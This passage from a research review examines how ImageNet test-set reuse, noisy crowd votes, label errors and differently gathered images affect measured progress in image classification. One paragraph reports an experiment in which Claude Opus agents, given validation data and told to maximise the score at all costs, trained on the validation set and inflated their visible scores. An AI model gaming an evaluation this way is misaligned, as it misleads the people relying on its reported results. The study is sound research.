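The two test sets have the same average vote, yet the network's accuracy is 6.5 points lower on the new one, with no overfitting. Detecting the problem requires votes from a new group of workers, because the new set's original average includes the lucky votes that got some images selected.

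Engstrom and colleagues derive a formula for a smoother version of this example. They assume that true frequencies follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with parameters α and β in the Flickr pool and α + 1 and β in ImageNet. With n workers per image, a share n/(n + α + β) of the matched set is then distributed like ImageNet, and the rest like the unfiltered pool. For α = β = 2, the share distributed like the unfiltered pool is 29% with ten workers and 9% with forty. Adding workers reduces the bias, but no finite number of them removes it.

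To check whether this had happened, Engstrom and colleagues showed all of ImageNetV2 and part of the original validation set to new workers, 40 per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas in the 2019 votes the new images had been slightly higher, at 73% against 71%. Both averages rose, probably because they paid workers more and admitted only those with a good record. These changes are unlikely to have caused the gap between the two sets, because workers could not tell old images from new ones.

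They also found the bias in the votes that Recht and colleagues had collected, so the finding does not depend on the new workers. When they repeated the matching with five votes per image instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noisy votes cause it. When they matched on five votes and checked the chosen images against the held-out votes, the five votes overstated the selection frequency by two to three points.

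Engstrom and colleagues estimated how networks would score on ImageNetV2 if its true selection frequencies were distributed like those of the original images. To do this, they gave more weight to the new images with high frequencies. When they used the frequencies from the 40 new votes per image directly, the average accuracy gap between the two test sets fell from 11.7 points to 5.7. But 40 votes are also noisy, so some of the bias remained. They then applied the jackknife, a standard technique that drops one worker at a time, measures how the result changes, and extrapolates to an unlimited number of workers. This reduced the gap to 4.6 points.

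Their last method models the noise directly. It estimates the distribution of true frequencies, and the accuracy at each true frequency, that best fit the observed votes and the networks' answers. The estimated gap is 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5, so by this estimate the matching accounts for about 8.1 points of the 11.7-point drop.

The correction does not revive the overfitting explanation, because the matching bias made the new images harder than the old ones and is therefore part of the distribution gap. It does weaken the finding that each point gained on ImageNet brings more than a point on the new images. A harder test set by itself steepens the line in percentage points, so the steeper slope depends on a test set that was harder than its makers intended. Removing most of the extra difficulty also removes most of the extra slope. Engstrom and colleagues get a slope of 1.13 ± 0.05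 for the uncorrected accuracies and 1.01 ± 0.09 for the corrected ones, so a one-point gain per ImageNet point fits the corrected data well.

The remaining 3.6 points could still include some overfitting. Engstrom and colleagues name two other sources they did not model. First, some workers select images more readily than others, which adds noise beyond the chance variation in ten votes. Second, the original images satisfied one group of workers around 2010 and another in 2019, whereas the new images satisfied only the 2019 group. If the two groups had slightly different ideas of what counts as a throne, for example, the original images would be clearer. Accounting for both effects would shrink the unexplained part further. So unless the new images were easier in some other respect, a penalty common to all networks, which the 2019 experiment could not exclude, is probably no more than about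 five points and could well be zero.

Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, acknowledge that the votes are noisy and base their argument only on what happens as the required selection frequency rises, not on any particular cut-off.

### How far repeated testing can mislead

Theory has long suggested that reuse should make a test set's scores unreliable much faster than seems to have happened with ImageNet. But if researchers fix k classifiers in advance and test them all on the same n images, the chance that any score is off by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). With 50,000 images and a thousand classifiers, all scores are within 1.0 percentage points of the classifiers' true accuracies with at least 95% probability. With a million classifiers, the margin is just 1.3 points, because it depends on k only through its logarithm.

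The guarantee fails once researchers look at the scores before choosing what to test next. The possible error then grows like √(k/n) for k classifiers and n images, which is about 14 points for a thousand classifiers and 50,000 images, ignoring constants. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack that reaches this rate on a task with two classes. The attacker submits random guesses for all the hidden labels, keeps the submissions that happen to score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each image. Each kept submission agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages into a score far above 50% on the test set. On any other data the result scores at chance, because the attacker has learned nothing about the images.

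Blum and Hardt propose a leaderboard that reveals less. Their Ladder mechanism compares each submission with the best score so far and publishes a new score only if it is better by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old one. With a margin of one point, the published score can improve at most about a hundred times, however many submissions arrive, so an attacker learns very little from it. Blum and Hardt prove that the error of the best published score grows no faster than (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). With n = 50,000 images and k = 5,000 submissions, that is about 7 points, again leaving out constants, against 32 for an ordinary leaderboard. With ten times as many submissions, the Ladder's figure rises to less than 8 points and the ordinary leaderboard's to 100.

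They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, in which 200 teams had predicted the quality of photographs. The Ladder withheld most of the scores, yet its ranking was almost identical to Kaggle's. But the contest had produced little overfitting, so the replay could test whether the Ladder is usable but not whether it is needed.

Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may follow the Ladder without knowing it. The same guarantee applies if people use a test set only to check whether a new method clearly beats the previous best, and ignore all other feedback from it. This may describe how the field adopts published ImageNet records, but day-to-day practice is looser. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) point out in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* that PyTorch's official ImageNet training example measures validation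 accuracy after every pass through the training data and keeps the best checkpoint, however small the improvement.

The protection also depends on having one notion of "best". Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, study leaderboards that score several criteria and let users weight them as they like. For a fixed number of criteria, the required test set size still grows only with the logarithm of k. But if the number of criteria grows like log k, the required size rises to the order of √k, as for unrestricted adaptive testing. This is a much greater threat to multi-task benchmarks for language models, which Allouah and Duchi successfully attacked, than to ImageNet, where papers mostly compare one or two accuracies.

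ImageNet's 1,000 classes also make its test set harder to overfit. A random guess is right half the time with two possible labels but almost never with 1,000, so an overall score reveals very little about any single image. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) shows that k submissions to a test set with n images and m classes can inflate accuracy by at most about the larger of √(k/(mn)) and k/n, up to logarithmic factors. While k is below n/m, an attacker needs roughly m times as many submissions as with two classes to get the same effect. For ImageNet n/m is only 50, so the relevant limit is usually k/n. For 5,000 submissions that is 10 percentage points, compared with 32 for two classes. The paper's attack that reaches the k/n limit generally takes an impractical amount of computation. *Optimal multiclass overfitting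 by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) later settled how much overfitting is possible for any number of classes.

Feldman and colleagues deliberately tried to overfit the 50,000 ImageNet images, starting from a network with about 75% accuracy rather than from random guesses, as an attacker would in practice. Their best method concentrated on the images where the network was least sure and chose only between its top two guesses, which turns the task back into one with two classes. It gained about three points with 5,000 submissions, roughly the amount that remains unexplained in the corrected ImageNetV2 gap. Researchers who were trying to improve their networks are unlikely to have gained as much from overfitting by accident.

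*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) adds that real networks make similar mistakes, so testing many of them gives few chances for one to score well by luck. If two networks were right on exactly the same images, testing both would carry no more risk of a lucky score than testing one. Among 66 of the ImageNet classifiers from the 2019 experiment, two networks were either both right or both wrong on 85% of images, on average. Networks with the same accuracies but independent mistakes would match on 62%.

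Mania and colleagues use this to calculate how many networks one can safely test. An exact calculation gives a higher limit than the general formula above. If the networks have 75.6% accuracy, the average of the collection, one can test 257,397 of them on the 50,000 images before the risk of any score being off by more than a percentage point exceeds 5%. With the measured similarity taken into account, the limit is about four times as high. Both limits assume that nobody looked at earlier scores when choosing the networks. For adaptive choices, Mania and colleagues prove that similarity can also help, but only if the networks a researcher might try are similar enough, which is much harder to check.

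### What happens when people reuse test sets

Kaggle's contests come close to the experiment that Recht and colleagues could not run on ImageNet. Kaggle splits the test set in two, shows teams their scores on the public part during the contest, and ranks them at the end on the private part. Both parts come from the same collection, which largely removes the distribution gap. In 2019 Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared the two rankings in more than a hundred contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, as Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) recount in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes the public ranking as a remarkably good guide to the private one, even though thousands of teams may enter a contest. There are exceptions, and Blum and Hardt mention many complaints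 on Kaggle's forums about inflated public scores. Contests are also much shorter than the time ImageNet has been used as a benchmark.

The result was similar for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits that researchers have used for even longer. Mania and colleagues report that Chhavi Yadav and Léon Bottou released a new MNIST test set in 2019 and observed no overfitting.

Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect of tuning on the test set by deliberately doing it. They trained 36,000 models on five tasks. For CIFAR-10, they repeated the experiment 30 times for each of eight architectures, with a new random division of the images each time. In each repetition, they trained 30 versions with different settings, such as the learning rate, and picked the best version twice, once by accuracy on a separate validation set and once by accuracy on the test set.

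Choosing model versions on the test set raised the average CIFAR-10 test score by only 0.08 to 0.18 points, depending on the architecture, and left the order of the eight architectures unchanged. Repeating the whole procedure with different random data splits and starting weights changed the scores by more than that. On CIFAR-10.1, the replica by Recht and colleagues, versions chosen on the original test set and versions chosen without it had the same accuracy up to noise, so the small gain was specific to the old images.

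The unchanged order is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Fregonara and colleagues note, their CIFAR-10 architectures were too far apart in accuracy for tuning to reorder them. The order hardly changed even when they tuned one architecture on the test set and the others on validation data. Their better evidence on rankings comes from the other four tasks, where that unfair comparison reordered many models but tuning all of them on the test set almost never did. Tuning on the test set also inflated scores more on those tasks, by 0.2 to 2.8 points on three language tasks with much smaller datasets.

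Trying thirty random settings is also far less tuning than people have done on ImageNet, where thousands learned from one another's results for years. The authors say that methods which build on earlier scores could overfit more. Still, their experiment shows that a single round of careless tuning matters little on a large image test set. On tabular data, *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) finds that tuning misleads more often on two-class tasks than on tasks with many classes. This agrees with the theory of Feldman and colleagues, although the two kinds of task used different metrics.

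Bertran and colleagues had AI agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus, improve image classifiers and other models by trial and error for up to several hundred rounds per task. For ImageNet, they split the 50,000 validation images in half, and the agent saw its score on only one half after each round. On ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and the six other tasks, the visible and hidden scores rose together.

They then gave the agents even less information, much as the Ladder does, telling each agent after a round only whether its new model had beaten its best one so far. The agents did as well as before or slightly better, and on the five classification tasks the visible and hidden scores differed by at most 1.9 points. This supports Blum and Hardt's conjecture about researchers, since the agents evidently did not need the precise scores that make overfitting possible.

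Overfitting did appear when Bertran and colleagues deliberately encouraged it. They gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. For several tasks, they also made the validation set smaller or added wrong labels. The agents began to train on the validation data, and at 38 of 102 checkpoints the visible score was more than 10% better than the hidden one.

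The ImageNet part of this study shares a limitation with the CIFAR-10 experiments of Fregonara and colleagues. The agents knew the standard architectures and training methods, many of which human researchers had developed by watching their scores on all 50,000 validation images. Any overfitting from that work would raise the scores on both halves of the validation set equally, so comparing the halves can't detect it. The agents also had only ten minutes on eight processors for each training run, which kept their ImageNet accuracy well below that of published networks.

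## Correcting the labels of the original images

Testing networks on new photographs can show whether they have adapted too closely to the 50,000 original validation images, but not whether they have learned the quirks of ImageNet's labels. Recht and colleagues deliberately copied ImageNet's labelling procedure, along with the rest of its collection process, when they built ImageNetV2. A network that has learned which of several objects in an image ImageNet tends to name will therefore score higher on ImageNetV2 too. To address this, several research groups have kept the original validation images and replaced the labels.

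### What a single label leaves out

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) traces many of the problems to the way ImageNet's workers judged one class name at a time, without knowing the other 999. The team tested this on 10,000 validation images, ten per class. The candidate labels for each image, about 14 on average, were the original label and the top five predictions of ten networks. When new workers judged the candidates one at a time, as in the original project, they chose another class at least as often as ImageNet's label for nearly 40% of the images.

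A second group of workers then saw the most plausible candidate labels side by side, chose one label for each distinct object, and picked the main object. More than a fifth of the images (2,156) had objects from two or more classes. For 650 of those, most workers picked a main object that did not match ImageNet's label.

Networks scored about ten points lower on images with several objects, but this gap nearly disappeared when the team accepted the name of any object shown. Even where people preferred another object, networks matched ImageNet's label far more often than they would have by naming one of the objects at random. In one example the label is "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet, while people mostly notice the military uniform. Pictures in the helmet class often show uniforms, but pictures in the uniform class rarely show the helmet, so when both appear, a network can raise its ImageNet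 score by naming the helmet, without getting better at recognising objects.

### Smaller gains on better labels

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, measured how much of the progress on ImageNet remains with better labels. They picked six of 19 networks whose predictions together covered nearly every valid label. The team kept the original label where all the networks' predictions matched it. Five raters reviewed each of the other 24,889 images and chose which of up to eight candidate classes it showed. A statistical model that estimates each rater's reliability combined their answers. After dropping 3,163 images left with no label, the team had 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. They named these labels ReaL, for "reassessed labels". A network's top prediction counts as correct if it matches any of an image's labels.

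| | Accuracy on ImageNet labels (%) | Accuracy on ReaL labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.36 | 62.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.10 | 82.94 |
| NASNet-A Large | 82.60 | 87.56 |
| BiT-L | 87.55 | 90.54 |
| Noisy Student | 88.38 | 90.55 |
| The original labels | 100 | 90.02 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, accuracy rose by 19.7 points on the old labels and 20.1 on the new ones. From ResNet-50 to Noisy Student, it rose by 12.3 points on the old labels but only 7.6 on the new ones. Beyer and colleagues report that the slope of new-label accuracy against old-label accuracy is 0.86 for the weaker half of their networks and 0.51 for the stronger half. A least-squares fit to the 29 pairs of accuracies they publish gives higher slopes, 0.97 and 0.58, but the slope is still lower for the stronger half.

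Models score higher on ReaL, which by itself flattens the slope in percentage points. But the slope also falls in log odds, from 1.17 between AlexNet and ResNet-50 to 0.93 between ResNet-50 and NASNet-A Large, and 0.65 between NASNet-A Large and Noisy Student. The higher scores therefore explain only part of the diminishing returns.

Individual classes suggest a reason. Beyer and colleagues imagined a recogniser that has all the valid labels for an image and picks one at random. On the class "desktop computer", whose pictures usually also show a monitor and a keyboard, it would match ImageNet's label 29.9% of the time, while Noisy Student matched it 71.1% of the time. Over 253 similarly ambiguous classes, the strongest networks beat the random recogniser, and Beyer and colleagues conclude that they exploit biases in the labelling. Networks might also beat it by naming the most prominent object,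 which is a real skill, but that can't explain the images on which Tsipras and colleagues found that networks agreed with ImageNet's label and people did not.

By 2020 the best networks also agreed with the ReaL raters slightly more often than ImageNet's original labels did. Noisy Student led BiT-L by 0.83 points on the original labels and by 0.01 points on the ReaL labels. The ReaL comparison slightly favours BiT-L because it was one of the six networks that proposed candidate labels, and a correct answer that no network proposed counts as wrong.

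The training labels come from the same pipeline and cause similar problems. When Beyer and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 900 passes through the data instead of 90, its accuracy fell by 0.1 points on the ImageNet labels and 0.9 points on ReaL. They then removed the roughly 10% of training images whose labels disagreed with BiT-L's predictions, and changed the training objective to allow several labels per image. With these changes, the 900-pass run reached 78.5% on ImageNet and 84.1% on ReaL, which is 2.5 and 1.6 points higher than the standard 90-pass run.

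Some recent progress was certainly real. When raters reviewed the answers that counted as mistakes, the stronger networks had made fewer clear ones.

### Trained people on the same images

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, found no flattening. Three of them reviewed the top predictions of 72 networks on 20,000 validation images and 20,683 images from the three versions of ImageNetV2, and marked each of the 182,597 distinct predictions right or wrong. They found more than one valid label for 18.2% of the validation images. Accepting any valid label raised a network's accuracy by a median of 8.9 points, and the new scores had an almost perfectly linear relationship with the old ones. But these networks date from 2012 to 2018, and in the data of Beyer and colleagues, most of the flattening in log odds comes after NASNet-A Large, a 2018 design.

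Five of the authors then learned to do the task. They practised on other validation images, wrote a 400-page guide to confusable classes and consulted a dog-show judge. Each of them then labelled a shuffled mix of 1,000 ImageNet and 1,000 ImageNetV2 images, at a median of 26 seconds per image. Three of the five had reviewed the labels of these images earlier, so the group waited six months before starting. The two who had not reviewed them also scored higher than the best network.

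The five people scored from 91.9% to 97.3% on the ImageNet images and from 91.1% to 96.7% on ImageNetV2, and each person's two scores differed by at most a point. Every network lost about five to eight points. ResNet-50 fell from 84.2% to 75.7%, and the best network, first trained on a billion Instagram pictures, fell from 95.5% to 89.6%. With 1,000 images per set, the test could have missed a small drop in human accuracy, but not one as large as the networks'. ImageNetV2's pictures therefore seem no harder for people who know the classes, although the statistical correction showed that crowd workers found them more doubtful.

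People and networks also made mistakes on different images. All ten images that every person got wrong showed animals, nine of them dogs. On the 590 classes of inanimate objects, the best person exceeded 99% accuracy on both test sets, while the best network reached 95% and 89%.

A loss of five to eight points is well below the 11 to 14 that networks lose when only one label counts, so images with several valid labels seem to account for part of the ImageNetV2 drop. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) reports two valid labels for 23.85% of ImageNetV2's images and more than two for 24.03%. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* treats such images as a primary cause of the drop. For an image with three valid labels, it compares them with a network's top three guesses, and the gap between the two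 test sets then shrinks substantially. This reduction can't simply be added to the statistical correction, because many of the images that crowd workers found doubtful probably show other objects besides the labelled one.

*When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) took the relabelling further with expert labellers and merged classes that overlap or contain one another.

### The 2026 re-annotation

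Volkov and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 validation images from scratch. They trained seven annotators in-house and gave them related classes in groups, typically about seven at a time. Before labelling a class, an annotator looked through its images and wrote a definition that fitted them. This was often necessary, as with the class "tiger cat", which contains striped house cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers.

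The annotators drew a box around every object that belonged to an ImageNet class and stood out when they first viewed the image. The team had originally asked them to mark every visible object, but some objects covered only a few dozen pixels, and the labels depended on how hard each annotator looked.

To help the annotators, a detector proposed boxes around objects, and OpenCLIP, a network that learns from captioned pictures, listed the 20 most likely classes with examples. In a second pass, the annotators see suggestions from multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text. In an earlier relabelling of 625 classes, Kisel and colleagues had shown annotators the images where their labels differed from those of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The annotators adopted the model's label or added it to their own in about half of those cases.

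Volkov and colleagues found several valid labels for 33.3% of the images and no ImageNet class in 3.8%. About 12% of the original labels are wrong, including those of the 1,886 images without any ImageNet class, 2,763 that show one class other than the labelled one, and 1,387 that show several classes but not the labelled one.

It is less certain which labels are wrong than how many are. *Hard or Mislabeled?* compares the new annotation with ReaL, leaving out the images on which the 2026 annotators were unsure. It finds that 11.1% of the original labels are wrong according to the new annotation and 15.7% according to ReaL. The labels of 3,008 images are wrong according to both, but another 2,402 are wrong only according to the new annotation and another 4,448 only according to ReaL. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators are not experts on animals and that model suggestions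 may have influenced them. The second pass is still under way, though the team expects only minor changes.

### Which networks gain

Volkov and colleagues scored ten models on the 48,114 images that contain at least one ImageNet class. The table gives percentage accuracies for six of them. The last column covers the 2,763 images that show a single class other than the one in the original label.

| Model | Original labels | New labels | Single class, wrong original label |
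|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.33 | 91.38 | 35.58 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 89.82 | 90.52 | 36.30 |
| SigLIP2-g | 86.74 | 88.99 | 42.60 |
| DINOv3 | 86.49 | 87.69 | 35.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.54 | 77.64 | 46.11 |
| Gemma 4 | 69.48 | 74.87 | 45.93 |

EVA-02 and EfficientNet-L2 trained on ImageNet's labels. SigLIP2-g learned from pictures paired with text and classifies an image by finding the class name that fits it best. EVA-02 leads SigLIP2-g by 4.6 points on the original labels and by 2.4 on the new ones. Between these two networks, a one-point lead on the original labels thus corresponds to about half a point on the new ones, close to the slope that Beyer and colleagues found for the stronger half of their networks. The lead also shrinks in log odds, from 0.48 to 0.27, so the drop isn't only an effect of scale.

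EVA-02 is ahead wherever the original label is valid, but it is among the weakest of the ten models on images whose label is wrong. The published scores allow a rough estimate of how often it repeats such errors. Even if all its correct answers on images with a valid original label matched that label, EVA-02 would still be about 1,370 images short of its score on the original labels. It must therefore have matched at least that many labels that the annotators rejected, which is a third of the 4,150 images with wrong labels. A network could make some of these mistakes without learning them from wrong labels, because those labels often name lookalikes, but a network trained on labels with the same errors has an obvious reason to repeat them.

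GPT-5.4, a general-purpose OpenAI model, gains far more, from 72.5% to 77.6%. It answers in its own words, and Volkov and colleagues then pick the class name closest in meaning, so some of its remaining errors may come from this matching step. The 2026 annotators had seen suggestions from language models and from OpenCLIP, which might favour similar models. The older sets of labels can help check for this, because the suggestions behind them came from earlier image classifiers. EVA-02 leads GPT-5.4 by about 19.5 points on the original labels. The lead shrinks on all three older sets, but by different amounts, to 18.1 points on the labels of Shankar and colleagues, 13.9 on ReaL, and 10.9 on the labels of Tsipras and colleagues.

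The models' ranking changes less than the gaps between their scores. EVA-02 and EfficientNet-L2 stay first and second, and only the next five models, which are all within three points of one another, change places.

Further gains on the original labels will be harder to interpret. *Hard or Mislabeled?* finds 1,892 validation images that 66 ImageNet-trained networks all get wrong, and 61% of those with a clear verdict are mislabeled. A network can raise its ImageNet score on the mislabeled images only by predicting the wrong label.

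### One object, one answer

Accepting any valid label also makes the test easier. In a picture of a barbershop that also shows a television, a vase and a wall clock, a network is right if it names any of them. Volkov and colleagues therefore warn against comparing these accuracies with the single-label scores of the past decade.

The simplest remedy is to use only the 31,448 images with one valid label. On these images, EVA-02 scores 91.5% and SigLIP2-g scores 89.7%, a lead of 1.8 points.

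Volkov and colleagues also use the boxes to crop crowded pictures into images with exactly one annotated object each. They discard every box that overlaps another, then enlarge each remaining box in all four directions as far as possible without touching a neighbour. This yields 38,628 crops, which cover 82% of the original picture on average. SigLIP2-g scores 78.87% on them and EVA-02 77.81%, so their order reverses. The team did not run GPT-5.4 on the crops because of the computing cost.

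However, networks like EVA-02 learned from whole photographs, while a crop removes part of the scene and may leave a small object near the edge. When the team cropped tightly around every object, EVA-02 fell to 58.0% and SigLIP2-g only to 71.4%, which suggests that EVA-02 relies more on the surroundings. The reversal on the enlarged crops may therefore be due as much to unfamiliar framing as to better labels.

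### Label errors in test sets derived from ImageNet

Many later test sets use ImageNet's classes with new pictures, and nobody has re-annotated most of them by hand. Volkov and colleagues estimate how many of their labels are wrong from the answers of GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, two models that tend to make different mistakes. They take the images on which the two models agree. On ImageNet's validation set, the new annotation contradicts the shared answer 4.74% of the time, which measures how often both models are wrong together. On ImageNetV2 the models agree on 6,801 images, and the shared answer differs from the label 11.15% of the time. The excess is

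(0.1115 − 0.0474) × 6,801 ≈ 436 images.

The same calculation gives 433 wrong labels among the 7,500 images in ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that an earlier network misclassified, and 2,861 among the 50,889 in ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings. Volkov and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because they leave out wrong labels on images where the two models disagree.

The bound holds only if the models are wrong together as often on the new pictures as on the old ones. If the new pictures are harder, the models will share more mistakes, and the calculation will count the extra ones as label errors. ImageNetV2 also has only one label per image, so the calculation can count a valid label as an error when both models predict another object in the picture.

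For ImageNetV2, a human relabelling supports the estimate. *Hard or Mislabeled?* finds 726 ImageNetV2 images that all 66 networks get wrong. According to the relabelling, 67% of these have a wrong label, so these images alone account for about 485 wrong labels. For ImageNet-A, one annotator who did not see any model answers rejected 10% of the labels on the 140 images they could judge (95% interval: 5% to 16%). The bound of 433 images corresponds to 5.8%.

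## Testing on differently gathered images of the same classes

ImageNetV2's pictures were gathered in the same way as ImageNet's, and the relabelling projects kept the original pictures, so neither can show how well a network handles pictures of the same classes gathered in another way. Since 2019, several groups have tested ImageNet networks, without retraining, on photographs that people were asked to take in their homes, web images chosen by their captions, video frames, and household pictures from dozens of countries.

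### Objects out of their usual place

ImageNet mostly shows a chair upright, from a familiar angle and against a typical background, and a network can learn to rely on all three. In *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues tried to remove these cues by asking crowd workers to photograph objects in their own homes, using randomly assigned object rotations, backgrounds and camera viewpoints. The dataset contains 50,000 pictures in 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

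On the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, networks from AlexNet to PNASNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. The choice of classes explains little of this drop, because ImageNet's pictures of those classes are only slightly harder than its pictures overall. ObjectNet's pictures are easier in one respect, since the object is usually in the centre with nothing in front of it. Accuracy on ObjectNet rose with accuracy on ImageNet over the six years these networks span, but the gap remained large.

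Barbu and colleagues released ObjectNet only as a test set and forbade training on it. They also put a one-pixel red border around every image so that anyone can check whether a training set contains copies.

Some of the drop on ObjectNet occurs because a photograph taken in a home usually shows other things besides the intended object, which is also the cause of ImageNet's labelling problems. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, ran networks on the isolated object instead of the whole scene and recovered about 10 to 15 points of the published loss. The remaining drop is at least 25 points, about twice what the same generation of networks lost on ImageNetV2.

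### Images chosen by their captions

ObjectNet's pictures are deliberately odd, so they can't be used to judge how unusual ImageNet is among ordinary pictures. Shirali and Hardt studied that question by rebuilding ImageNet without anyone looking at the pictures. They started from LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million images with their accompanying text from web pages between 2014 and 2021. An image could enter their dataset, LAIONet, only if its caption contained a WordNet synonym for an ImageNet class, and 21 million images passed this step.

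Matching synonyms alone isn't enough. For example, "puma" is a synonym for the cougar class, but on the web it usually means the sportswear brand. Shirali and Hardt therefore also compared each caption with the class's name and dictionary definition. They used CLIP, which converts texts into lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar, and kept only captions above a strict similarity threshold. They dropped images that matched several classes or contained the class name as written text. This left 822,000 images in 915 of the 1,000 classes.

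Networks trained only on ImageNet data lost 5 to 12 points on LAIONet when every class counted equally. They lost another 5 to 10 when each class counted in proportion to its number of images, partly because they did worse on the more common objects. Most of the highly accurate networks lost at least 10 points, so the networks that lost less were presumably mainly the less accurate ones. If so, a one-point gain on ImageNet went with a gain of less than a point on LAIONet, although Shirali and Hardt do not report a slope.

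LAIONet's pictures might be harder than ImageNet's, or its labels worse. CLIP, which can classify images without training on ImageNet, scored within two points of its ImageNet accuracy on LAIONet. This is evidence against both possibilities, but it is not decisive, because LAION's makers had used CLIP to discard images that did not match their text, and Shirali and Hardt used it again to compare captions with classes. When they rebuilt the dataset using a different language model for this comparison, the networks scored 10 to 15 points lower than on ImageNet. In a version with only the 50 best-matching images per class, strong ImageNet networks scored 7 to 10 points lower.

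The two datasets did differ in how much the images within a class resemble one another. Shirali and Hardt measured this by comparing CLIP's numerical descriptions of every pair of images in a class. In almost two thirds of the classes, LAIONet's images were clearly less alike than ImageNet's, and the networks recognised fewer of the images in the classes where the difference was large.

Their explanation is that choosing pictures by looking at them produces a less varied dataset than choosing them by caption. Suppose that half of all teapot photographs on the web are typical and half are unusual in some way, and that people write "teapot" under both kinds equally often. Choosing by caption then keeps the mixture at half and half. If workers instead look at the pictures and accept 90% of the typical ones and 40% of the unusual ones, typical pictures make up 0.45/(0.45 + 0.20) = 69% of the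 result, and the chance that two random pictures are both typical rises from 25% to 48%. Every picture in the set still shows a real teapot, but unusual ones are underrepresented.

LAIONet's images were selected by their captions, while the selection for ImageNet also depended directly on the images. A caption carries much less information than a picture, so selecting by caption can distort the mix of pictures only a little. Strictly, LAIONet's selection also depended on the images, because LAION's makers had filtered them using CLIP, which processes images as well as text. That filter probably removed some unusual pictures, which would make LAIONet look more like ImageNet and hide part of the difference.

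Shirali and Hardt support this account with three experiments:

- They compared the three versions of ImageNetV2, which differ in how many workers had to agree on a picture. As the required agreement rose, the pictures in a class became more alike, and the set moved away from LAIONet and towards ImageNet.
- For about a third of ImageNet's training images, other researchers had recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags from Flickr. Many of these texts fit other classes better than the one ImageNet assigned, so the text alone can't explain why those images were chosen.
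- For each recovered text, they looked up the LAION image with the most similar caption. In almost 70% of classes, the images found in this way were clearly more varied than ImageNet's.

The ImageNetV2 comparison has another possible explanation, because pictures on which workers disagree are more likely to have doubtful labels as well as being more varied. The other two experiments avoid that problem but depend on the recovered texts, which may lack some of the text the search engines used around 2010. Together, the experiments are good evidence that ImageNet's filtering favoured typical pictures, but it is less clear whether the workers or the search engines contributed more to this.

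### Accuracy beyond the line

Both datasets show that networks lose accuracy when the source of the pictures changes. To test whether a method reduces this loss, one has to separate that effect from a general improvement in accuracy. Suppose network A scores 80% on ImageNet and 75% on a shifted test set, while network B scores 90% and 76%. B is more accurate on both, but it loses 14 points while A loses five. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) proposed a measure that accounts for a network's ImageNet accuracy.

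They first fit a line, in log odds, through the accuracies of standard networks, meaning those trained on ImageNet alone with no special method for coping with shifts. Let β(x) be the accuracy that this line predicts on the shifted set for a network with accuracy x on ImageNet. The effective robustness of a network f is then

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is its accuracy on ImageNet and acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted set. If the shifted set has only some of ImageNet's classes, acc₁ counts only the images of those classes.

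Noisy Student, which also learned from Google's JFT images, scores about 88.4% on ImageNet. According to the line, a standard network at that level would score β(88.4) = 79.8% on ImageNetV2, a drop of 8.6 points. Noisy Student scored 80.9%, a drop of 7.5 points, so its effective robustness is 80.9 − 79.8 = 1.1 points.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 networks under 213 conditions, including new photographs, video frames, and many artificial distortions of ImageNet images. On the photographs and video frames, the standard networks' accuracy fell close to a line when plotted against their ImageNet accuracy. The line's R² was about 1.00 on ImageNetV2 and 0.95 on both ObjectNet and one set of video frames. It was 0.83 on a second set of video frames, probably because that set is small and its categories match ImageNet's poorly. Better architectures scored higher on both ImageNet and the new images,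 but no higher on the new images than the line predicted.

Most methods for making networks more robust also did not raise accuracy on new photographs above what ordinary ImageNet accuracy predicted. Many researchers had trained networks to withstand corruptions such as blur and noise, or tiny malicious changes to the pixels. Success against corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, and success against malicious changes had a correlation of −0.05.

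A network with a high ρ can also be less accurate on the shifted images than an ordinary network. Networks trained against malicious pixel changes beat the line by 6.7 points on average in a test that counts the worst answer over neighbouring video frames. But the ResNet-50s trained this way were less accurate on the original images, and on the shifted frames they scored 8.5 points lower on average than ordinary ResNet-50s. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted set when one adds the method to a given network. A method is useful only if both ρ and relative robustness are positive.

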